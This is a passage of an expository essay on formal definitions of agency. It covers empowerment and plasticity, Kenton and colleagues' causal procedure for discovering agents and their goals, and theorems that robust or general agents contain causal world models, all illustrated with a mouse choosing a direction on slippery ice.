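Suppose a switch turns a town's street lights on or off each minute according to the decay of a radioactive atom. If an engineer sets the switch by hand, the lights follow, so the switch really does influence them. The channel from the switch to the lights has a capacity of 1 bit per minute, compared with the mouse's 0.19 bits per trial. A switch without a sensor strictly has no empowerment, but adding a light meter would give it the full bit, even if the readings had no effect on the switch. Few people would call the switch an agent, so influence is not sufficient for agency.

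Capacity depends on how many outcomes actions can reliably distinguish, not on how large or important those outcomes are, so a switch for a single desk lamp would also score 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge something similar in an evolutionary example. If an animal living in complete darkness could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

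Suppose a rat that can find its way through complicated mazes is held in a tube too narrow for it to turn round. If the investigator considers only where in the room the rat ends up, its empowerment is zero, yet it could still run the maze if someone opened the tube. A test that counted the rat as an agent only when the tube was open would be measuring the rat's situation rather than the rat itself.

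The investigator can avoid a score of zero by including the rat's whisker movements, which it can feel, or by choosing a period long enough to include its release. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the answer depends on such choices. In their example, the model includes only one of a man's possible actions, turning on a lawn sprinkler. When the sprinkler breaks, he loses his agency relative to that model, though he may still be free to walk around the garden. They also do not use the word "agent" for a completely paralysed person with no way to choose an action.

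An agent therefore needs influence over an outcome to steer it, but not to have the goals and abilities that would guide its behaviour in other circumstances. For example, even without a cage, the mouse's empowerment falls to zero on ice where it slips half the time, although the mouse itself has not changed.

### How far observations change actions

The random switch differs from a rat in that nothing it observes affects what it does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this missing quantity, which they call plasticity. For a system λ and a set of environments *E*,

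Plasticity(λ, *E*) = max I(*O* → *A*), where the maximum is over the environments in *E*.

I(*O* → *A*) is the directed information from observations to actions. To calculate it, the investigator works out how much the earlier observations reduce uncertainty about each action, beyond what the earlier actions already do, and adds up the results. The general version also works for selected stretches of time. Plasticity is zero for a system that always chooses with the same probabilities, follows a timetable or responds only to its own past actions. The random switch and the clockwork mouse therefore score zero in every environment.

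The definition of plasticity mirrors that of empowerment, since a system's observations are its environment's outputs and its actions are its environment's inputs. Abel and colleagues prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, how much Alice's moves influence Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

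Abel and colleagues' other main result is a trade-off between empowerment and plasticity. When one system interacts with one environment, its empowerment and plasticity over the same stretches of time cannot add up to more than the information its actions or its observations could carry, whichever is less. With ten actions and ten observations that each have two possible values, the limit is 10 bits. The limit holds because the two flows together make up all the information that the actions and observations share. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse can learn the most from the light at one end, where the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, and learns nothing new from the light at the other end, where it controls the light completely.

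This result concerns the influence a particular system actually exerts, not the influence available to it. If an environment repeats every action back, some system could send it 10 bits in ten steps. If a system repeats every observation back, some environment could send it 9 bits, because the system's first action comes before any observation. These potentials total 19 bits, with no trade-off between them. The theorem limits what can happen within a single interaction, and Abel and colleagues add that a system can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

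They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, though they leave a full analysis to later work. Requiring both excludes the random switch, which has influence but does not respond to anything, and a thermometer that nobody reads, which responds but has no influence. On this view, an agent must be part of a loop in which its actions affect what it observes and its observations affect what it does.

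Whether a system meets the condition depends on the choice of environments. Plasticity is zero in any environment that responds deterministically to actions, because the observations add nothing to what the actions reveal. No system on the grid with the box would have any plasticity, however carefully it watched where it was going. A mouse that has finished learning and always goes right also scores zero as long as the ice stays the same. Abel and colleagues suggest considering a set of altered environments, which would give this mouse a positive score but leave the clockwork mouse at zero.

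The symmetry causes a more serious problem. If a mouse has both empowerment and plasticity in relation to the ice and cheese, then the ice and cheese have both in relation to the mouse, so they would count as an agent whenever the mouse did. This is not a problem in poker, where both sides are agents, but on the ice we cannot tell from the two numbers which side is pursuing something.

They also cannot show whether a system responds in a way that serves its goals. Suppose one mouse repeats its last choice if it got the cheese and switches if it did not, while another does the opposite. On the original ice, the first goes right 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. After the first trial, each mouse's observations fully determine its next choice, so both have a plasticity of 0.88 bits per trial. Both also have 0.19 bits of influence available. But the first gets the cheese 58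 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent.

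## Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

Measuring influence shows whether a mouse's choice affects where it ends up, and reversing the ice shows whether the mouse then chooses differently. Kenton and colleagues combine these ideas by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They also describe a procedure for turning the results of experiments on a system into a diagram of any agents in it, including what each one decides and what it pursues.

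### Acting for a reason

The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". Suppose a firm charges ten pounds for a product because it expects this price to bring the most profit. If that expectation is its reason, the firm would probably change the price if it found out that customers had become less willing to pay. Kenton and colleagues infer that a system moved by reasons would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. "Knew" here covers both a person being told about a change and a mouse learning about it from repeated trials.

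The rock that happens to block a pipe does not meet this condition, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A plumber looking for a rock to block the pipe does meet it, because the plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe. A mouse with only two options can also meet it, since even a policy that consists of one number can change. The condition therefore avoids the difficulty that Orseau and colleagues' method has with single choices.

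MacDermott and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his lawn sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he might water it less. His watering affects how green the grass is on a particular day, but the way grass responds to water in general also influences his watering habits. A diagram that shows only the sprinkler and the grass cannot represent this second influence, so Kenton and colleagues add variables for it.

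### Mechanisms as variables

An ordinary structural causal model of the mouse on the ice contains the mouse's choice *D*, its final square *X* and its utility *U*, with a rule for how each depends on its causes. Kenton and colleagues turn each rule into a variable, marked with a tilde. *D̃* is the mouse's policy. *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice, given by the probability *p* that the mouse moves the way it chose. *Ũ* is how getting cheese depends on the mouse's square, given by the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right. *D*, *X* and *U* are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one trial, and the variables with tildes are mechanism variables. A model that contains both kinds is called a mechanised structural causal model.

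Every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, and mechanism variables can affect each other. If the mouse learns that the ice has changed and starts going the other way, there is a causal link from *X̃* to *D̃*. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanism variables but not among object-level variables. For example, when two mice compete for cheese that is on the right with probability 0.55, each mouse's best direction depends on the other's policy, so each policy influences the other. Huhns and Singh looked for a change in behaviour when they added a second copy of a program. In this kind of model, that change would appear as a link between two policies.

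An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Picking up the mouse on one trial and putting it in the left-hand square changes *X* and may keep it from getting the cheese, but it gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Changing the ice for every trial changes *X̃*, and the mouse can learn about this change and settle on a new policy. To measure the policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then records many choices, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

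Repetition also helps to decide which variables are mechanisms. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, Ryan Carey objected that applying the definition to a physical system requires a way to separate the mechanism variables from the rest. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, replied that this division follows naturally when the same situation occurs repeatedly, and pointed to an example in the paper.

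In that example, a program repeatedly chooses between the arms of a gambling machine. The machine's odds affect what the program wins in round one, and what it wins affects its policy in round two. If we leave the choice and win of round one out of the diagram, the odds of round one appear to affect the policy of round two directly. We can then treat the odds as one variable, which an experimenter sets for both rounds at once, and take "the policy" to mean the policy in round two. This gives a link from the mechanism for winning to the mechanism for choosing. The link runs in the opposite direction to the one from choice to win because the program learns from earlier rounds, not because anything travels backwards in time.

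### Telling ends from means

If the mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, it might value being in a particular square, getting the cheese, or both. To find out which, the experimenter needs to break the connections between variables in a way the mouse can learn about.

Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For instance, the experimenter could hand out cheese with the same probability in both squares, so that getting cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position. Because the new arrangement applies on every trial, the mouse can adapt to it.

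Kenton and colleagues use such interventions to define a terminal edge, which marks a variable that an agent values for its own sake. A link from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* when structural mechanism interventions have cut *W* off from everything it directly affects.
2. The mechanism of *V* no longer responds to the mechanism of *W* when structural mechanism interventions have cut *V* off from everything it directly affects.

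The response must remain under at least one way of cutting off *W* and disappear under every way of cutting off *V*.

Condition 1 separates ends from means. A person who works only for the pay will lose interest in how much work is available once pay no longer depends on work. Condition 2 separates purposeful responses from mechanical ones. Suppose the machine that supplies the mouse's cheese gives off heat, so that supplying more cheese makes the ice more slippery. The mechanism for the mouse's position then responds to the mechanism for getting cheese, and without condition 2 the mouse's final square would count as a decision made in pursuit of cheese. But the machine still warms the ice if the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is. The response doesn't depend on what the mouse's position brings about, so the link between the two mechanisms is not terminal.

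### Drawing the links

The first stage of the procedure, Algorithm 1, finds the causal links and labels the terminal ones. To check whether *W* directly affects *V*, the investigator holds every other variable fixed, which rules out indirect effects, then changes *W* and looks for a change in the probabilities of *V*'s values. If the probabilities change under any setting of the other variables, the investigator draws a link from *W* to *V*. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets cheese, but it has no effect once the investigator fixes the mouse's final square. The diagram has links from choice to square and from square to cheese, but none from choice to cheese.

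This method also works when mechanisms affect each other in a loop, because fixing all the other variables breaks the loop. But it requires many experiments. The mouse's six variables form 30 ordered pairs. If each variable has just two settings, the four variables held fixed have 16 combinations, so a full search could involve 480 comparisons. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, which was Kenton's estimate in the comments for the whole search. But the number of combinations to try for each pair also doubles with every extra two-valued variable. The paper mentions that standard methods could be faster if the investigator makes further assumptions.

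For the mouse, the important comparisons concern its policy. The next table shows how the probability of getting cheese from each choice depends on the ice and the cheese.

| Probability *p* of moving the way it chose | Probability *q* that the cheese is on the right | Going right | Going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
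| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

All of these figures follow from a formula for how much better it is to go right than left:

P(cheese | right) − P(cheese | left) = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

On the original ice this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving most of the cheese to the left changes the sign of the second factor, so a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left, and the investigator draws a link from *Ũ* to *D̃*. Making the mouse slip three times in four changes the sign of the first factor, so the mouse again learns to go left, and the investigator draws a link from *X̃* to *D̃*.

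The fourth row shows why the investigator has to change one mechanism at a time. If the ice and the cheese change together, going right is still the better choice, so an adaptable mouse behaves like a clockwork one. Each change also has to be large enough. If *p* drops only from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still gives a 0.58 chance of cheese, so the mouse has no reason to switch direction.

The investigator then tests which of these links are terminal. In the last two rows, both squares are equally likely to contain the cheese, so the mouse's position doesn't affect its chances of getting it. The second factor is zero, so the slipperiness no longer matters. A mouse that wants only cheese, and doesn't change direction without a reason, will not respond to further changes in the ice. The link from *X̃* to *D̃* therefore fails condition 1, so the mouse's position is only a means to something else.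 A mouse that also liked being in the right-hand square for its own sake would still respond to the ice, and that link would be terminal.

The link from *Ũ* to *D̃* meets condition 1 because getting cheese has no further effects in this model. To check condition 2, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square, whichever way it chose to go. Its choice then no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The link is terminal because this response disappears.

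### Reading off the agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled edges into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of it. Every other variable is a chance variable. In the ice example, the only terminal edge runs from *Ũ* to *D̃*, so *D* is a decision, *U* is its utility, and *X* is a chance variable.

Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if and only if a chain of terminal edges connects them. If the mouse took two steps to reach the cheese, both of its choices would respond to the cheese's position, and the algorithm would assign them to one agent.

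This solves two problems with measures of influence. The clockwork mouse has as much influence over its position as an ordinary mouse if both directions count as options. But its policy doesn't respond to the ice or the cheese, so all its variables are chance variables. The ice, unlike an ordinary mouse, does not count as an agent, because its slipperiness stays the same whatever policy the mouse follows. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism of Alex Flint's earlier definition of an optimizing system as a part of the universe that predictably moves towards a small set of states. This definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment.

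However, the game graph does not show whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that avoids cheese would go left at first and right once the cheese had moved, producing the same graph. To tell the two mice apart, the investigator has to look at which way each one's policy changed.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph, given assumptions about how rational the agents are and what the experimenter can change. Algorithm 3 instead starts from a game graph and derives the links that should exist between mechanisms. It includes a link from a variable's mechanism to an agent's policy if information about that mechanism could still be relevant to the agent's utility, given the decision and everything the agent observed when making it. A researcher who has drawn a game graph by intuition can use the algorithm to derive predictions from the graph and test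 them.

### A system with no agents

Some systems contain no agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, but no mechanism responds to any other. Altitude, air temperature and snow are probably like this. Air temperature depends on altitude, but the physical law that connects them doesn't adjust if a change in the clouds makes snow more or less likely at a given temperature. In such a system, Algorithm 1 finds no links between mechanisms, and Algorithm 2 returns an ordinary causal diagram with no decisions or utilities.

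Many researchers who infer causes from data assume that all systems follow the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues note that agents violate it. A mouse's policy changes with the ice, and someone who sees that a well-trained mouse has started going left can infer that something else has changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect the principle to fail for much sociological data and for data that machine-learning agents generate during training.

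### Two agents in one learning system

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts the reward from each possible action, and the other, the actor, uses these predictions to choose an action.

Suppose such a program controls the mouse. The critic's output *Q* is a pair of predicted rewards, which after enough practice are 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left. The actor's choice *A* affects the final square *S*, which affects the reward *R*. Kenton and colleagues assume that the actor's only goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction, so its utility *Y* is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic is scored on the accuracy of this prediction, so its utility is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)². If the actor goes right and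 gets the cheese, *Y* is 0.70, *R* is 1 and *W* is −0.09. If it goes right and misses the cheese, *W* is −0.49. The critic gets the best average score by predicting the true probability of getting the cheese.

Now the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four. If the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, the critic still predicts 0.70 for going right, and the actor still goes right. But if the critic can learn, and the actor occasionally tries both directions, the critic's predictions change to 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left. The actor then goes left because the critic's policy has changed. There is therefore a link from the ice to the critic's policy, but no direct link from the ice to the actor's.

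The edge from the ice to the critic's policy isn't terminal, because the critic would ignore the ice if rewards did not depend on the mouse's square. The terminal edges run from the mechanism of *Y* to the actor's policy and from the mechanism of *W* to the critic's policy. No terminal edge connects these two pairs, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents with different goals.

This corrects the easy mistake of treating the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance variable. A diagram drawn that way looks reasonable but gives the wrong answer, which led Paul Christiano in 2019 to raise doubts about using such diagrams to analyse incentives. Under a standard rule, a single agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Neither the square nor the reward lies on a path from *Q* to *W* in this diagram, so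 it implies that the system is not trying to influence where the mouse goes or whether it gets cheese, even though the program's purpose is to get the cheese.

The procedure shows that the actor's choice is also a decision, so the diagram is wrong. Because there are two agents, the rule for a single agent does not apply, and Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new rule for influence that several agents exert together. They also offer a simpler diagram with one agent that chooses an action to gain a reward. This diagram omits the critic but is still accurate, and it does show an incentive to influence the square and the reward.

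This is a useful clarification, not an experimental discovery. Kenton and colleagues knew how actor-critic systems work and derived the results of the interventions from the design. They did the same for their other examples, including the mouse. Everitt wrote in the comments that he saw the work's main value as conceptual, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed.

### Whether adaptation requires a model of the world

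A system that adapts when its actions have different effects might need to know something about how those effects come about, depending on how well it adapts and whether it gets any practice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs, and what range of changes it can handle. They mention regret, the shortfall compared with the best possible policy, as a common measure of performance. If the mouse keeps going right after the ice reverses, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, and its regret is 0.40.

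*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuitive argument that low regret requires causal knowledge. A system that can secure its utility despite all sorts of disturbances must account for how the immediate causes of that utility work. Those causes have their own causes, which may also be disturbed, so the system must account for them too, and so on back through everything that affects the utility.

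Reliably producing the same result isn't enough for this argument. Nuclear bombs, for example, reach their end states in almost any surroundings. In a discussion of *Clarifying the agent like structure problem*, one commenter replied to this example that bombs succeed by brute force and do the same thing everywhere, so a theorem about world models might have to require actions specific to the situation.

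In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about systems that adapt to changes in their environment. They consider tasks in which no single policy is best in every environment. The system makes one decision, which affects its utility but not the environment. Someone changes the environment and tells the system what has changed, and the system must then choose well without practice. It must do this for every change in a large class, which includes fixing any variable at some value, transforming its value by some rule, and applying such changes at random with any given probabilities.

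If a system always chooses the best policy under these conditions, we can infer from its policies the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. This is true of almost all such tasks. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but not its average.

The proof works by finding the point at which the system changes its mind. Suppose there is no ice, so that a mouse gets the cheese whenever it chooses the correct side, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*. Before each trial, the experimenter moves the cheese to the left with probability *m* and otherwise leaves it alone. Imagine that we could tell the mouse the value of *m*. The cheese is now on the right with probability (1 − *m*)*q*, so an optimal mouse switches from right to left when

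(1 − *m*)*q* = 1/2.

If the mouse switches at *m* = 0.44, then *q* is about 0.9. We can therefore work out where the cheese usually is from what the mouse would do under different values of *m*, without looking at the cheese.

If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1, it could switch anywhere between *m* = 0.39 and *m* = 0.50, and our estimate of *q* could be anything from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. For the tasks they consider, having good policies for all these changes is therefore equivalent to having a good causal model.

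They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are most at risk without first experimenting on them. To do this well for any treatment, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

### Where the theorem does not apply

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) criticizes the assumption that the system's decision does not affect its environment, since many real tasks violate it. The mouse on the ice also violates it, because the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets cheese. Richens and Everitt expected that researchers could remove this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves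 a version of the theorem for tasks in which actions change the environment.

The theorem's requirement that a system adapt without practice is a more serious obstacle to applying it to everything that meets Kenton and colleagues' definition. Suppose a mouse only keeps a tally of how often each direction has recently brought it cheese. It mostly goes the way that has worked better and sometimes tries the other. If the ice reverses, the tallies gradually change and the mouse starts going mostly the other way. It is an agent by the causal definition, but it has no model of the ice. Its tallies settle at 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left if it slips one time in four and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but also if it slips one time in ten and the cheese is on the right three times in four. If we told this mouse that the ice would reverse tomorrow, it could not use the information.

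The theorem shows that the demanding kind of adaptation Richens and Everitt study requires a causal model. Learning by trial and error doesn't require one, so a system that is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense doesn't necessarily understand its environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the theorem too broadly when they say it shows that adaptation requires a causal model.

### New goals instead of new environments

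In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about systems that can pursue many goals in one environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probabilities of moving between them stay the same. They also assume that the system can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

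Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to *n*, the system succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. If *P* is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, then an investigator who knows only the system's policy can calculate an estimate whose error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a mouse that moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, the bound is 0.06 if *n* = 101 and the mouse succeeds as often as possible. The bound is the same if *n* = 1001 and the mouse succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. So even a system that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

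To extract this information, the investigator offers the system a choice between two incompatible goals. On the ice, the mouse might have to choose right 100 times, returning to the middle each time. It must commit to reaching the right-hand square either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. An optimal mouse chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large. It switches at *r* = 75, which shows that it moves the way it chose about three quarters of the time.

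Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of randomly generated experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was small and fully observable. The theorem also assumes full observability, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

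A second theorem in the 2025 paper shows that a system needs no world model if it pursues only immediate results. To reach the right-hand square in one step, a mouse has to know which direction is more likely to take it there, but not the exact probability. The original mouse, which makes a single choice on each trial, can therefore be excellent at this even if no one could work out from its policy how slippery the ice is.

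Adapting to new environments also requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables always change at the same moment, a system may be able to achieve any goal without knowing which causes the other. But if someone intervenes on one, the system has to know whether the other will change too.

### What it means to contain a model

Both theorems improve on the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). Richens and colleagues argue that this theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state, and not, as people often think, that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. The function could give the same action in every state. If such a function counted as a model, the clockwork mouse would have a model of the ice, because it always turns right.

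The newer theorems require much more than a fixed rule, but they concern the information a policy contains, not how a system stores or uses it. The look-up machine over which Kagan and colleagues disagree with followers of Dennett is an example. If its table listed a good action for every goal and every history of events, an investigator could extract an accurate model of the environment from its answers, even though the machine never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem neither shows that an agent uses its world model to plan nor settles what the agent knows about its environment.

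## How the causal verdict depends on the modeller's choices

Kenton and colleagues need five assumptions to prove that their procedure finds the right agents, decisions and utilities. Even when these hold, the result depends on which variables the modeller includes, where the modeller draws the system's boundary, and over what period the system may adapt. The 2022 abstract of *Discovering Agents* announced an algorithm for discovering agents from data. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions" in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*.

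### The five assumptions

The proof assumes an experimenter with complete control over the system. On the ice, the experimenter could stop the mouse from slipping and always put the cheese on one side. The result would be the pattern that marks a decision: the mouse's policy would change when the experimenter moved the cheese to the other side, but would stop doing so once the experimenter placed the mouse at random.

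This requires the experimenter to be able to make every variable depend on its causes in any way. Suppose the experimenter could move cheese from right to left but never put more than half of it on the left. As long as the mouse usually moves the way it chose, going right would never be the worse choice, so a mouse that wanted cheese could behave just like a clockwork one.

The procedure also assumes that agents choose the best available policy after every change. If there are several agents, each one's policy must be the best response to the others'. A rat that presses a lever out of habit breaks this assumption, so the procedure would not identify its pressing as a decision, even if the same rat pressed a lever to get food in a different box.

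The agent must always break ties between equally good policies in the same way. If the experimenter places the mouse at random, for example, neither direction is better. If the mouse goes right while the cheese is on the right, then happens to switch to the left when the cheese moves, its policy would seem to respond to the cheese even though its choice had no effect. The procedure would classify the response as mechanical and miss the decision.

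Another assumption is that only decisions respond to what they bring about. This prevents false positives, but it comes close to assuming what the procedure is supposed to establish. If birds with longer beaks reach more food, for example, beaks may grow longer over many generations. Beak length then responds to the food supply, and it would stop responding if beaks no longer affected feeding. The procedure would therefore label beak length as a decision and food as its utility. Anyone who denies that evolution makes decisions has to say that the assumption fails here.

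The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, that these decisions and utilities form a single connected group, and that separate agents do not share a utility. If a man chooses his lunch for its taste and his lottery numbers for money, and neither choice affects the other's goal, the procedure counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this as a simplification because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made such unrelated choices.

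Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds every decision, but it may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't. The model must include a variable the agent cares about, and the experimenter must be able to change that variable in a way that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to.

### A merged pair and a missing agent

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the assumption about connections. In one, a human and a robot each make two decisions, and all four affect a utility they share. The human knows what they want, but the robot can only infer it from what the human does. Terminal edges therefore link all four decisions, and the procedure merges the human and the robot.

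Kenton and colleagues suggest that memory might help to separate them. If one agent made all four decisions and remembered everything it had known, it could plan its last decision first and work backwards, so its policies would not depend on each other in a loop. The human's and the robot's policies do form a loop, because the best way to signal depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the best interpretation depends on how the human signals. However, a forgetful agent's policies could also form a loop, so this repair might split one agent into two.

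The other example is abstract, but an owner and a cat can illustrate it. The owner warms one of two baskets each night, and the cat chooses a basket before it can feel which is warm. The cat wants to be warm, while the owner only cares that the cat sleeps in the left-hand basket. On any single night, warming the left-hand basket doesn't affect where the cat sleeps. But if the owner warms it every night, the cat will learn to go there.

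The procedure identifies the cat as an agent but misses the owner. The test for direct links holds the cat's policy fixed, so the cat cannot learn and the owner has no reason to prefer either basket. The assumptions about optimal policies also exclude an owner who plans to train the cat, because under them, agents respond only to each other's existing policies. This is a serious gap because people often influence others by following a predictable policy, as when a shop prosecutes every thief to deter future ones.

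### Which variables the model includes

Kenton and colleagues show how the labels depend on the choice of variables with the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the thermometer, and the thermometer affects whether the reading is correct. Three modellers each include different variables:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness of the reading |
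|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and reading | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

When the modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading as variables, they find that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading, the blueprint appears to be designed to produce a certain thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the goal.

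These results are consistent because the two models define the thermometer's mechanism differently. In the first model, the mechanism is how the finished thermometer depends on the blueprint. In the second, it is how likely each kind of thermometer is, which already includes the effect of the designer's work.

The same happens with the mouse on the ice. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's final square becomes its utility. If the modeller leaves out the mouse's choice instead, the final square becomes the decision, because it seems to respond to the cheese. When most of the cheese moves to the left, the share of trials in which the mouse ends up on the right falls from 75 to 25 per cent. If the modeller includes only the mouse's choice, the choice has nothing to respond to, so the model contains no agent.

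Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change, and to choose them so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. This excludes some models. For example, a model shouldn't have separate variables for whether the mouse is in the left, middle or right square, because the mouse can't be in two squares at once.

Their own treatment of utilities can conflict with this advice. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility is a separate variable, an experimenter should be able to raise one without affecting the other, but this is logically impossible. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat a utility as a function of other variables, so both agents can value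 the same number of bicycles differently.

### Where the system ends

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room is hot. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent by the same definition.

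Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs that learn by reinforcement. Once training has ended, the program usually keeps its policy even if its actions start to have different effects. Training it in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process as a whole is an agent, while the trained policy by itself generally is not. They emphasize that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that made them.

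It is less clear that the thermostat itself contributes to the agency. A carpenter would make a different chair if people's knees bent the other way, so a chair together with its creation process is also an agent. Even the clockwork mouse is part of an agent if its maker wanted it to reach the cheese, though here, as with the thermostat and the chair, the maker does the adapting.

Ryan Carey raised a similar problem in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper, asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers.

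Everitt also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, whereas the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described these ideas as half-developed, but an experimenter could test for the difference by changing the environment at different times. The thermostat would be designed differently if the heater became a cooler beforehand, but it wouldn't adapt if the change came after it left the factory. A trained mouse would still adapt if the ice changed long after its birth.

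Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system plus its history as an agent. He also thought that a learned policy could not be an agent, since it is either an abstract description of behaviour or such a description stored on a device. The second objection is easily met by asking instead whether the machine that follows the policy is an agent.

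### How long the system has to adapt

The boundary matters because different processes adapt over different periods. Evolution may take thousands of generations, training may take weeks, and a person may adapt in seconds. Suppose three programs each control a mouse on the ice, and each finished training in a world where the mouse didn't slip and the cheese was always on the left. The first program learned to go left every time. The second can see the cheese and learned to go towards it. The third is a language model that reads a description of each trial, including where the cheese is, and the results of earlier trials. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change.

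| Change after training | Always goes left | Goes towards the cheese it sees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves to the right | Left | Right | Right |
| Mouse slips three times in four | Left | Towards the cheese | Away from the cheese, after some trials |

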